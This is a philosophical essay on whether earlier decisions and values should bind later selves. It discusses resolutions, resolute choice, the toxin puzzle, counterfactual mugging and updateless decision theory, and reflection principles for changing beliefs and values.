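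In *Strength of Will*, lecture notes for a course at MIT, Holton (2009) says that it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, conclude that one should revise it, and then not revise it. But he says it can be rational not to reconsider, even if doing so would have led to a different answer. His example is the captain of a ship under attack. The captain knows only roughly where the attacker is, but could find the exact position by waiting and calculating. Since he expects further attacks that will need his attention, he plans to fire a barrage across the whole area when the time comes. This uses more missiles than necessary but leaves him more time to deal with the other attacks.

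Second thoughts can come from good reasons as well as from temptation. The philosopher Schwenkler gives the example of someone who plans to spend the morning working on a paper. He would be mad to stick to the plan in a family emergency, but the chance to watch soccer in his office is no reason to drop it. Holton adds that a person may abandon a resolution without weakness of will if they become convinced that it rested on a false premise, unless that conviction came from the desire they had resolved to resist. He also admits that people can't decide case by case whether to reconsider, because by then they have already started reconsidering, so they have to rely on habits they formed earlier.

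On this account, both a past decision and a decision made today about the future stand until there is a good reason to reopen them. If Fernando resolves to give away the 10%, he can expect his older self not to cancel the gift just because he sees an advertisement for a cruise. But he can't expect his older self to keep giving after thinking it through properly and concluding that the money should go to his children. Fernando should treat his old resolutions in the same way. None of this requires him to think of his earlier and later selves as different people.

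### Kauppinen's dilemma

Dorsey's argument from cooperation is for a stronger requirement than this default. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen argues that it fails whether or not the selves are distinct.

Dorsey gives the example of a knitter who expects her self ten weeks from now to finish what she is making today, but ignores what she began ten weeks ago. Dorsey says these attitudes are incompatible with what she owes to herself.

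Suppose the three knitters are distinct selves. Prudence concerns one's own interests, so today's knitter isn't being imprudent if she ignores the earlier knitter's project. Kauppinen also doubts that she could be committed to the later knitter's finishing the sweater, any more than to a stranger's finishing it. He considers whether she might be morally wronging the earlier knitter, but finds this highly implausible because a self that exists only for an instant can't have duties or be owed anything.

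Now suppose there is just one knitter. The old project was hers, and its success is part of her good. Asking why she should care about it is like asking why she should care about her good at an earlier time. Kauppinen sees no special puzzle here, since Dorsey already accepts that we can affect our past good. The knitter should care about the success of her past efforts for the same reason that she cares about her present ones.

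A defender of symmetry can point out that this second answer does not challenge Dorsey's conclusion. Kauppinen agrees that people should care whether their past projects succeed, and rejects only Dorsey's argument for it. The charge of inconsistency also applies even if there is only one self. A woman breaks her own rule if she drops last year's decisions on a whim today while thinking it would be wrong to drop today's decisions on a whim next year.

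It is also doubtful that being one person removes the puzzle. The patient in Parfit's hospital knows that yesterday's ten hours of agony would have been his own, and he still hopes that they happened. Kauppinen himself has defended this kind of bias for pains and pleasures. So the fact that a past good or harm was mine can't by itself show that I should care about it as much as a future one, and the question still needs an answer. Kauppinen needs a further reason to treat projects differently from pains, and he offers the reason that we can be proud or ashamed of what we did long ago.

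The other half of the dilemma can also be challenged. Kauppinen's objection to moral duties between selves concerns selves that exist only for an instant. Blandine loved music for years, and in that time she made plans and gave things up for them. If that whole period is treated as one self, it is a more plausible candidate for fair treatment than a momentary one. Kauppinen allows that a large enough break in a person's life might justify serious talk of a past self. Ignoring such a self would not be imprudent but might still be unfair, which is closer to Pettigrew's view than to Dorsey's.

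### After careful reconsideration

The default protects decisions from whims and temptations, but it is much less useful to someone who has reconsidered carefully and now has different values. Suppose Blandine thinks about music and physics for a year and still prefers physics. According to Nefsky and Tenenbaum, a person who has changed her mind but acts on her old view is not acting autonomously. She is at best akratic, meaning that she acts against her own judgment. Holton would say that it is irrational for Blandine not to revise her plan once she has concluded that she should. Bratman's requirement does not apply, since she no longer thinks her grounds for choosing music are good enough. She also differs from his drinker, who can expect to return to her earlier opinion after the party.

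Kauppinen asks which choice in such cases would be better for the person. He imagines that he grew up in a religious cult, where his main project as a teenager was to fill a lake with trash. After meeting outsiders, he abandoned the project halfway through and began developing recyclable solar cells. He could now complete either project just as easily. It seems obvious that he should finish the solar cells, which might suggest that present aims count for more than past ones.

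Kauppinen then reverses the case. He imagines that he has been developing solar cells and is close to a breakthrough when the cult converts him, and he now wants to fill the lake with trash. He thinks it would be better for him to finish the solar cells, unless the side effects, such as being shunned by the other members, were too severe. If he chose the lake, it would be fitting for him to regret it. The solar cells should take priority in both versions because they are more worthwhile, whichever project came first.

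When two projects are equally worthwhile, Kauppinen gives the present one priority by default. Completing a project one has rejected is unlikely to bring much joy. And since intentions work by excluding conflicting plans, a person can't rationally be indifferent between a goal she has and one she merely could have. Blandine's old goal of becoming a musician has the same standing as the goal of becoming a surgeon, which she never had. It has lower priority because she doesn't have it now, not because it is in the past. Kauppinen concedes that philosophers have struggled to explain exactly when and why our present aims have this authority.

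If music and physics are equally worthwhile, Blandine should therefore choose physics. The answer might change if she had given up music for a bad reason, as the convert gave up his solar cells. Pettigrew says only that her values changed abruptly. That is a weak reason, but nothing suggests that choosing physics is a mistake like filling a lake with trash.

The convert would also have trouble following Kauppinen's advice. He believes the lake is worth filling, and he may look back on his years in the laboratory much as the man who escaped the cult looks back on his childhood. To say he is wrong, we need a standard of what is worthwhile that doesn't depend on his present values. MacIntosh holds that a value can justify what someone does only while they hold it, and so would not accept that such a standard gives the convert a reason to go back.

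Even if we accept the standard, the convert's earlier decision explains little of why he should make solar cells. They would also be the better project for a man who had spent his whole life in the cult, if he had the skills to make them. On Kauppinen's account, the convert's past adds that finishing them would make his earlier years of effort a success. Fernando has put no such effort into his charities. He could use the cult case against his older self only by claiming that it is a mistake to prefer one's children to charity.

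## The view that one should follow the plan that was best at the start

Holton and Kauppinen both let someone drop a plan once she has thought it over properly and found something better to do. Some decision theorists are stricter and think she may have reason to carry out a plan because it was the best one open to her at the start, even when she can see, calmly and with plenty of time, that another act would now serve her better. If they are right, an earlier self can settle what a later self should do without knowing more or judging better.

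### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen gave this view its best-known defence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) and called it resolute choice. In *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998), he described the book as arguing that rational people can coordinate with their future selves by following plans they have deliberately adopted.

In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez compares resolute choice with two alternatives. The decision is like the one facing Strotz's planner, who values delayed rewards at half their size. The planner therefore prefers 100 on day 11 to 60 on day 10 until day 10 arrives, then prefers the 60. As before, a device that secures the 100 costs 5.

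| | What the planner does | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | Skips the device and takes the 60 | 30 |
| Sophisticated choice | Buys the device and gets the 100 | 45 |
| Resolute choice | Skips the device and waits for the 100 | 50 |

The resolute planner gets the same reward as the sophisticated one and saves the fee. McClennen defended resolute choice largely on practical grounds like this, arguing that resolute people can avoid every trap that sophisticated people can, and give up less to do so. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993), he complained that the standard theory makes people settle for second best, because it treats any rule they adopt as a mere maxim.

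The standard theory rejects resolute choice because it assumes that preferences are separable over time. On this assumption, a rational person considers only how she now values the outcomes still open to her, so on day 10 the planner should take the 60. A resolute planner who waits lets an old valuation outweigh her present one and therefore, as Bermúdez points out, does not maximise expected utility.

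McClennen expected critics to say that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so those who set out to be resolute will end up behaving like myopic choosers. If they were right, the planner who relied on willpower would get 30 instead of 50, and should have bought the device. Elster doubts that anyone can choose against a present preference, which leads to the same advice. Bermúdez notes that decision theorists have mostly discussed whether resolute choice is rational and have said little about how people manage it.

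McClennen answered that the later self has an incentive to cooperate, because both selves gain. If the planner had expected to give in, they would have bought the device on day 0, and the self of day 10 would have had to wait for the 100 anyway, with 5 less to spend. McClennen didn't want to rely, as Bratman partly does, on people simply liking to be consistent, because only some people do.

But on day 10 no device stops the planner from taking the 60, and they will still have saved the fee if they do. McClennen has shown why planners benefit from being people who will wait, but he still needs to show that waiting is rational once the day comes.

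### The toxin puzzle

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) separated these two questions. A billionaire offers a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she does. She doesn't need to drink the toxin to get the money, which will arrive hours before she would drink it, and she is free to change her mind.

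The money is harder to get than it first looks, because if she plans to pocket the million and leave the vial alone, she doesn't intend to drink the toxin. She can't intend to drink it while planning to change her mind after midnight either, since that is also a plan not to drink. Her son suggests hiring a hitman to kill her if she refuses the toxin, or signing away her fortune to a political party she dislikes. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters that she will drink the toxin.

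Kavka thought that she would find it impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to form the intention. She has good reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink and good reason not to. In his view, intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. People therefore can't form an intention merely because it would be useful to have, just as they can't adopt a belief for that reason.

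David Gauthier also defended keeping to plans, but he used a different comparison. He thought a person should carry out a plan if doing so leaves her better off than she would have been without the plan, even if dropping it now would be better still. Suppose a day of illness is as bad as losing 10,000 dollars. Making the plan and drinking the toxin is then worth 990,000 dollars, while never making the plan is worth nothing, so she should drink. Keeping the money and leaving the toxin would be worth a million dollars, but she can't get the money by planning to do that.

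Gauthier's test also releases people from some plans. Suppose an employee threatens to resign unless she gets a raise, and her employer refuses. Even if making the threat was a good gamble, carrying it out would now leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so the test allows her to stay.

Kavka's puzzle is awkward for anyone who denies that past decisions have any authority. At midnight, the woman knows that her decision will be in the past by the afternoon. If she thinks she will then be free to ignore it, and knows that she will have no other reason to drink, she can't sincerely decide to drink. She therefore can't make the kind of plan that would have made her rich. This is a disadvantage of ignoring past decisions, but it doesn't show that drinking is rational.

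Verbeek offers her only limited help. He argues that a person can have reasons for making a plan that are not reasons for the planned act, and the million is one of these. But his Ulysses keeps to his decision because he distrusts the judgment he will make outside the bar. The woman has no such reason to distrust herself, because in the afternoon she will correctly judge that the toxin can only harm her.

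### The counterfactual mugging

McClennen and Gauthier defended following plans that a person has actually made. In 2009, writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, began to discuss whether people should also follow plans they would have made if given the chance.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) introduced the standard example. The version here follows Wei Dai's retelling in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which swaps the two sides of the coin. Omega, a reliable predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks a woman for $100. On tails, it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Omega explains all this to her and tells her that the coin has landed heads. She had never heard of the game, and she will never meet Omega again.

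| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses 100 and refusing loses nothing.

The table assumes that Omega never makes a mistake, but paying can be the better policy even if Omega is much less accurate. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, whichever policy she has, the expected value before the toss is 5,000*q* − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − *q*) for refusing. Paying is better whenever *q* is more than 0.505.

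Nesov points out that someone who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay the $100. She would then pay gladly. In his story it is too late to sign such a contract, so she will pay only if her own reasoning leads her to.

The two main decision theories are causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the news would be that she had performed it. Under both, she should keep the money, since she already knows that the coin landed heads (LessWrong, *Counterfactual mugging*).

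Gauthier's test also seems to let her refuse to pay Omega after heads, because she would get nothing in return and would be $100 worse off than if she had no policy at all. The woman with the toxin, by contrast, has the million. The traveller in the case known as Parfit's hitchhiker also benefits. He is dying in a desert, and a driver who can predict his behaviour will take him to town only if he is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. Paying once he is in town leaves him poorer than refusing would, but far better off than if he had been left to die.

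### Updateless choice

Dai proposed a theory on which she should pay. He wrote it as a design for an AI's decision procedure, but it applies to anyone. An ordinary reasoner uses what she has learned to rule out possibilities, then picks the best act in those that remain. Dai's reasoner considers all the possibilities she cares about and asks what would follow in them if she were someone who responded to this information with this act. She still considers the tails case after the coin lands heads, because what she does after heads also determines what Omega predicts if it lands tails.

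In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), McAllister gives a formal version. A policy *f* assigns an act to every piece of information a person might receive. Before receiving any, she works out the expected utility of each policy:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a complete way that things might turn out, M is how likely *E* is if she follows *f*, and U is how much she values it. She finds the policy with the highest total, then does what it prescribes for the information she receives. In the mugging, the best policy prescribes paying after heads.

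Dai shows that the updateless theory, despite its name, usually agrees with ordinary learning from evidence. Suppose an urn contains five red and five white balls. Somebody draws them out one by one, and before each draw a person states the probability that the ball will be red. Her score rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to say 1/2 for the first ball, and then 4/9 for the second if the first was red, or 5/9 if it was white. She chooses this policy before the first draw, and it specifies how her later answers depend on the colors she sees. The theory departs from ordinary learning in cases like the mugging, where what a person would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

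The researchers Demski and Garrabrant later described the theory as recommending "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do", according to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post names Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory as the most similar theory in academic philosophy. Meacham advises people to act as they would have bound themselves to act. Unlike resolute choice, both proposals can guide the woman even though her earlier self never decided anything about Omega.

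### Yesterday's game and tomorrow's

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* says that causal and evidential reasoners refuse to pay when Omega asks, but would see the value of agreeing to pay if someone raised the matter beforehand. This suggests an argument for symmetry. Suppose that a causal reasoner learns of two games with the same stakes and the same odds. Omega will examine her and toss the coin for one of them tomorrow. It did both for the other yesterday, and has just told her that the coin landed heads. She commits herself to paying if tomorrow's coin lands heads, but refuses to pay for yesterday's. Yesterday's game was worth 4,950 to someone with a policy of paying, just as tomorrow's is, so she treats the games differently only because of the date of the commitment.

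She can reply that the date matters because causes come before their effects. A commitment she makes today can influence what Omega predicts tomorrow, but can't change a prediction it made yesterday.

This reply works if she commits herself with a device, such as a contract that makes refusing expensive. Tomorrow's self will then pay to avoid the forfeit, and we need not suppose that she owes anything to a past policy. She is as consistent as Strotz's planner. But suppose no contract is available and she merely resolves to pay. Tomorrow's self will know the coin has landed heads and that paying gains her nothing, so by today's reasoning she will refuse. Omega can predict this, so the resolution achieves nothing unless she expects tomorrow's self to reason differently from how she reasons now.

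She could say that only resolutions she has actually made bind her, not imaginary ones. Tomorrow she will have a real resolution to keep, but she made none before yesterday's toss. This position is consistent, and a defender of resolute choice might take roughly the same one. It answers the argument from the two games, but only by giving her real past decisions the authority she wants her present ones to have. Blandine did once plan a life in music, so anyone who takes this position can't dismiss her past as easily as yesterday's game.

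A causal reasoner might also be able to rewrite the rule by which she makes decisions. Suppose she does this on a Monday. If Omega will examine her on Tuesday, the rewrite will affect what it finds, so a rule that makes her pay is worth $4,950. If Omega already examined her on Sunday and will toss the coin on Wednesday, its prediction is fixed. A rule that makes her pay in this case has a 50% chance of costing her $100 and gains her nothing, so it is worth −$50. She therefore writes a rule to pay predictors who examine her after the rewrite and refuse those who examined her before it.

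If she has lost both games by Friday, her new rule will require her to pay in one and refuse in the other, because the rule permanently depends on the date of the rewrite. Her Monday self binds every later self but accepts no commitments from any earlier one. She isn't inconsistent, because the rewrite is a kind of commitment device. But an updateless chooser would pay in both games, so she has not become one.

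*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* says that this exception hardly matters for humans, because nobody has yet studied anyone closely enough to make such predictions. That is a good reason not to worry about Sunday's predictor, but it also means that a causal reasoner loses nothing by including the exception, so she has no practical reason to leave it out.

### Paying when the loss is certain

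The obvious objection to paying Omega is that the woman knows she will lose $100 by doing so. Nesov raises this himself, asking whether giving up the money can count as winning when the benefit exists only in a possibility she has ruled out.

One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined Omega appearing and saying, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse to pay." Anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. Another commenter answered that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, since the coin has already landed. Both seem right, because the first explains why the disposition is worth having and the second points out that the woman has already missed the benefit.

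A third commenter tried to make paying Omega seem natural. A company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. Its van reaches a man's house while he is out, so his neighbour Bob buys one for him and picks the losing ticket. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But Bob was doing a favour for a friend who will want to stay on good terms with him, while Omega has done nothing for the woman and will never see her again. The example shows that a good gamble can leave someone in debt when it fails, as long as there is another person to whom the debt is owed.

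The objection gets stronger as the loss grows. The philosopher William MacAskill described a case called Bomb, which the post on commitment retells with slight changes. A man must take one of two transparent boxes. If he takes the right-hand box, glitter will cover his living room and take him hours to clean up. In the left-hand box he can see a live bomb that will burn him to death if he takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that he would take the right-hand box. If it had predicted that he would take the left-hand box, it would have put nothing in it. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

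Someone with a policy of taking the left-hand box will almost always find it empty and avoid the cleaning. If he would accept such a tiny risk of burning to death to save a few hours, this is the better policy to choose in advance. He should therefore take the box with the bomb in it, according to functional decision theory, a relative of updateless choice developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

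Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it works out for the people who have it. Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He considers a case in which a person can take one or both of two transparent boxes. The second box contains $1,000, and a predictor puts a million dollars in the first only if it expects the person to leave the second behind. Almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Schwarz still thinks taking both is rational, because whatever a person sees in the boxes, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. People who take one box do better because they are offered more money.

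The post on commitment tries to avoid this dispute by giving up the claim that paying Omega is rational. It suggests that people should make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Taking the bomb is then an act of loyalty, or of cooperation with one's past self, and the man who takes it can admit that it is a terrible choice. The author says this is not their preferred view.

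This makes the man's behaviour easier to understand, but it weakens the argument for symmetry. Anyone who makes the commitment because of its good effects wants it to cover only future predictions, as the causal reasoner did on Monday. And if the man sees the bomb and finds he can break the commitment, the post gives him no reason to keep it except that he cares about being loyal.

### Which earlier standpoint counts

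Someone who accepts that she should follow the policy that was best from an earlier point of view still has to choose which earlier point of view to use. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to people who would have *refused* to pay Omega. Suppose that before the woman met either predictor, she had a probability *p* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega was then worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing was worth $10,000*p*, so refusing was better if *p* was more than about 0.33.

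She now knows that she is dealing with Omega. If she judges from her standpoint just before the coin toss, when she knew that Omega was about to make the offer, she should pay, but if she judges from a time when she thought she was more likely to meet No-mega, she should refuse. The instruction to judge from an earlier standpoint does not specify which one.

A defender of updateless choice would use the probabilities she had before any information arrived. This gives a definite answer, but people have no such starting point, because newborns have no beliefs about predictors. The problem is worse if Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin, because someone who has worked out the digit would have to treat a piece of arithmetic she knows as uncertain.

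One commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested that an AI might simply do what its creator would have wanted, and another called this "pass the buck" decision theory. For an AI, the earlier standpoint could be the programmer's. The woman in the mugging defers to a point of view even if nobody in her past ever held it. Omega's game therefore supports deferring to an earlier state of information, which may not be the standpoint of any earlier self.

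### Whether a theory that defeats itself must be false

The arguments for resolute and updateless choice often rely on the same complaint, that people who follow the standard theory end up worse off, by their own standards, than people who don't. Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, calls such theories self-defeating and lists McClennen and Gauthier among the philosophers who have rejected theories for this reason. He argues that it is a mistake to reject a theory because it is self-defeating.

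A theory can be self-defeating without contradicting itself. Fullhart imagines a selfish teenager whose parents will buy her a car if she completes 1,000 chores over the summer. She would rather do all the chores and get the car than do none, but she hates chores and knows she will almost certainly give up before the end. Doing all 1,000 chores is a better way to spend the summer than doing none. But on the first morning, given how she is likely to behave later, she should go out on the lake with friends instead of starting work. These verdicts are consistent because the first is about whole summers and the second is about what to do that morning. Fullhart calls these the Pattern Perspective and the Act Perspective.

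She can follow only one of them, and Fullhart thinks it should always be the Act Perspective. He compares the two to advisers with the same values. One uses everything she knows, including what she can expect of herself, and the other ignores some of it. He thinks she should listen to the first.

The Pattern Perspective can still justify criticism. In another of his cases, a professor could easily review a student's paper in time but knows he will watch James Bond films instead. He should decline the request so that the student can ask someone else, and people may still blame him for being unwilling to do the work.

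Fullhart's argument weakens the case for drinking the toxin. The standard theory costs the woman a million dollars, but if he is right, this is no reason to think the theory is false. She can regret being unable to form the intention without concluding that she would have had a reason to drink.

He doesn't discuss Omega's game, but his comparison with advisers applies to it. The adviser who knows the coin landed heads tells the woman to keep her money. A defender of updateless choice can reply that Omega never pays people who would listen to that adviser. Listening to the better adviser has no such drawback for the teenager, because nobody is rewarding her for ignoring what she knows. Fullhart has shown that the reply does not refute the standard theory, but someone who thinks good policies matter more than good acts can accept this and still pay Omega.

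### When values change

In Omega's game, the woman learns how the coin landed, but she wants money exactly as much as she did before the toss. The woman with the toxin dislikes illness as much at midnight as she will in the afternoon. McAllister's formula has a single utility function, U, which doesn't depend on the date or on what the person has learned. Dai's theory also uses one fixed utility function.

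Even the story about the bomb keeps the man's values fixed. In the version in the post on commitment, he wonders whether seeing the bomb has shown him that no amount of saved cleaning is worth any risk of burning to death. He then admits that he doesn't believe this, and that he would have been happy with his policy if he had been luckier. If he had changed his mind about what mattered, the policy would no longer have been best by his own values.

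Blandine, by contrast, has to decide which utilities to put into McAllister's formula. The best policy is to join the band if she uses the utilities she had at 15, and to study physics if she uses her present ones. With her present utilities, she can follow updateless choice perfectly, going back to an earlier state of information whenever the theory requires it, without ever giving her old love of music any weight. Someone who wants her to defer to her old values therefore needs a separate argument.

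Resolute choice usually deals with temporary changes in preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) limits its main discussion to people whose choices serve their lasting concerns badly. It adds in passing that someone whose concerns have changed so much that none last may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices. Unlike a dieter who gives in to cake, Fernando at retirement is not failing at something he still cares about.

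Fullhart discusses a case that goes further, which Hedden adapted from Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is fervently left-wing and knows that he will be just as fervently right-wing by middle age. He can now sign a contract that will give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60, he will be able to give another $50,000 to right-wing causes. If he does both, the effects will cancel out.

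| Where the money goes | Rank at 20 | Rank at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing causes only | 1 | 4 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Right-wing causes only | 4 | 1 |

At each age, giving serves his current values better, whatever he does at the other age. So he gives twice, although at both ages he would have preferred giving nothing at either age to giving at both. Fullhart thinks that he acts correctly each time. But if the nobleman noticed that he kept changing sides, Fullhart would advise him to stop giving to either side and to punish lapses. If he gave to the left, he would give to the right after his next change of heart, then go back to giving nothing. This works only if more changes are still to come, and Fernando and Blandine each change once.

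The case also shows that two ideas within resolute choice can conflict, namely that one should follow the plan that was best at the start and that both selves must gain. The 20-year-old thinks the best plan is to give to the left and then nothing to the right. If the older man is bound to follow that plan, he gets the outcome he likes least. McClennen's argument that both selves must gain supports a different plan, in which neither gives. When values stay fixed, the plan that looks best at the start also looks best later given the same information, so the two ideas do not conflict.

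McClennen's argument might apply to Fernando if binding himself cost money, say a fee of 1% of his pension for the irrevocable form. If he could trust his older self to keep a resolution, which costs nothing, he would not need the form, and his older self would give up 10% instead of 11%. Both selves would be better off. But the older Fernando would gain only because the younger one could have forced him to give, and he could gain still more by cancelling the donation. Blandine's 15-year-old self had no way to force her into the band, so on this argument Blandine has nothing to repay.

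## Changes in information and changes in values

A reader of *What We Owe the Past* argued that people have little obligation to their past selves because a past self is easy to persuade. Two people may drop a promise once both think it was a bad idea. If you made the promise to yourself and now see good reason to break it, the reader wrote, your past self "would be convinced the same way you were".

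Another reader gave the example of Alex, who vows at 20 to give money every month to a charity that installs play pumps, roundabouts that pump water while children play on them. At 30 he learns that the charity does more harm than good. If he could go back and give his younger self a short presentation, the younger Alex would not make the vow, because he wanted to make the world a better place.

Austin was not convinced. Suppose he promised himself last week to go to the gym, and this morning he feels lazy. He doubted that his lazy self could speak for the one who made the promise. The reply was that he would feel more justified in staying at home if the gym were on fire. Last week's Austin didn't know about the fire, and would have released him from the promise if he had. But he did know he might feel lazy, which is probably why he made the promise.

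These excuses suggest testing whether the earlier self would have agreed to the change of plan if it had known everything the later self has learned. Alex passes this test, but Blandine seems to fail it. As far as we know, she has discovered nothing about bands or universities that would have changed her mind at 15. She could only tell her past selves that she no longer cares about the emotional side of life, and Pettigrew thinks they would have been distraught to hear it.

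Alex has gone through an information change, meaning that his beliefs have changed but what he ultimately cares about has not. Blandine has gone through a value change, meaning that what she ultimately cares about has changed in a way that new facts alone don't explain.

The test works only if we give the past self the new facts but not the new values. If we also gave the 15-year-old Blandine her later love of physics, she would agree to study it, as would anybody given that love.

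People may also need time to absorb the facts. Brandt proposed that a good thing is one a person would still desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person repeatedly and vividly pictures every relevant fact, without anyone pressing values on him. If both of Blandine's selves went through this and still disagreed, their dispute would be about values, but if they came to agree, it would have been about facts that at least one of them had not absorbed.

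### A plan that waits for the weather

Suppose a woman is planning a party for Saturday. An outdoor party is worth 10 to her if the day is dry and nothing if it is wet, while an indoor party is worth 6 in any weather. On Monday she thinks dry and wet weather are equally likely.

| Plan | If dry | If wet | Expected value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors whatever the weather | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Indoors whatever the weather | 6 | 6 | 6 |
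| Decide on Saturday | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The best fixed plan is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8, so on Monday she would give up as much as 2 to keep the choice open. She also has good reason to want Saturday's self to look out of the window.

This is an instance of a general result. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits I. J. Good with showing in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free evidence can't lower a person's expected utility. The result can fail when other people respond to what she knows, or when a predictor such as Omega has already responded to what she would do with the knowledge.

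Now suppose Saturday is dry, but her values have reversed. She gives the outdoor party a 6 and the indoor one a 10, so she moves everyone inside. She gains 4 by her new values and loses 4 by Monday's. Monday's self would still object if told about the weather, since it had already planned for a dry day.

If on Monday she foresees the reversal, leaving the choice open is worth only 6, because she will hold the party indoors whatever the weather. This gives her a reason to bind herself, but a contract that forces her to hold the party outdoors is worth 5, which is less than leaving her changed self free. She needs an arrangement that depends on the weather but not on her new tastes, such as asking a friend to choose on Saturday according to what she wanted on Monday. That would be worth 8, so she would accept a loss of up to 2 to secure it.

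If someone asks her later selves to follow her plan whatever they learn, she asks for something worse by her own standards. A sensible request therefore makes an exception for new information. By temporal symmetry, she owes her earlier selves no more than this. So Alex can stop giving to the play pumps and still expect his later selves to keep his present vows until they learn something relevant.

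Monday's self has no similar reason to make an exception for new values. If the woman thinks next year's self would be wrong to abandon her plans merely because its tastes had changed, she can't dismiss the same complaint from last year's self. The reader's objection therefore answers the argument for symmetry where information has changed, but not where values have. The argument still doesn't affect Strotz's planner, because he makes no claims on his later selves.

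### Why later beliefs usually deserve more trust

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, the Reflection Principle, for people who have opinions about their own future opinions. In symbols,

P₁(*A*, given that P₂(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

Here P₁ is a person's confidence now and P₂ is her confidence at a later time. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70% confident today. If she thinks tomorrow's figure is equally likely to be 60% or 70%, she should be 65% confident today.

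Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, illustrates a more general version with a weather forecaster, Piero, who gives a forecast in the evening and updates it overnight for the morning news. One evening Piero announces a 50% chance of rain. Someone who has studied his methods works out that his morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. Piero's evening forecast is then defective by his own standards, and he should lower it at once. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion should lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold.

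In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes the principle as treating one's future selves as experts. They deserve this because a later self normally remembers what the earlier one knew and has learned more since. Pettigrew credits Briggs with showing that the principle follows from the laws of probability if a person is certain that she will change her beliefs only by Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Nobody feels torn between her past and present beliefs about the weather, because the present ones already contain whatever was useful in the past ones.

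But a later self is an expert only if it has changed in a reasonable way. Pettigrew imagines that he has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows from experience that in ten minutes he will be very confident that he is floating in outer space. He shouldn't believe it now. Van Fraassen says that most of his critics used examples of this kind, in which someone foresees a period of malfunction, as Ulysses did.

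Pettigrew also describes a case in which nothing malfunctions. Someone has studied a large body of data about a possible stock market crash, and the data would justify any confidence between 44% and 47% that it will happen. He starts at 45% and drifts up to 46% over two hours in which he learns nothing. Even if he foresaw this drift, he would have no duty to start at 46%, because the later opinion is no better informed than the earlier one. Later selves deserve extra weight only for the extra evidence they have.

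Even when a present self should take a later self's view into account, it may be right to move only part of the way towards that view. Pettigrew adapts an example by Michael Titelbaum and Matt Kopec, in which ten people judge each hypothesis. Nine of them always agree and are right, while the tenth is wrong, and nobody can predict which one will be wrong. Suppose the ten are a woman's present self and nine of her future selves. She judges that a hypothesis is true and is 90% confident in it. She then learns that one future self, picked at random, disagrees. There was a 10% chance that she would be right and the pick would be the one dissenter, and a 10% chance that she would be the dissenter herself. These two possibilities are equally likely, so her confidence should fall to 50%.

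Desires can obey a similar rule. *Desire Reflection*, a 2008 blog post by Wolfgang Schwarz, considers someone who knows she will learn something tomorrow that makes her desperate to visit Hamilton next weekend. She should already want to go. Schwarz adds that this holds only if the new desire is a response to evidence, rather than the result of something like a knock on the head.

He also shows that a later self with more information can wish the earlier self had chosen differently, even though the earlier self made no mistake. Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket that gives her a 50% chance of $1,000. Without a ticket, she has only a tiny chance of winning, through an administrative error. Later she forgets whether she bought a ticket and learns only whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't pay the dollar. She can predict this, but she should still buy the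 ticket. Her later self has no complaint against her, because it would also have bought the ticket if it had known only what she knew.

A foreseen change of values is harder to deal with. Piero has a little son, Pierino, who now values one block as much as three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He sells three marbles for a block today. A year later he pays nine blocks to get the three marbles back. He regards both trades as fair at the time, but he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. (Van Fraassen once relied on arguments about sure losses like this, but no longer thinks they are a good basis for discussing what people should believe.)

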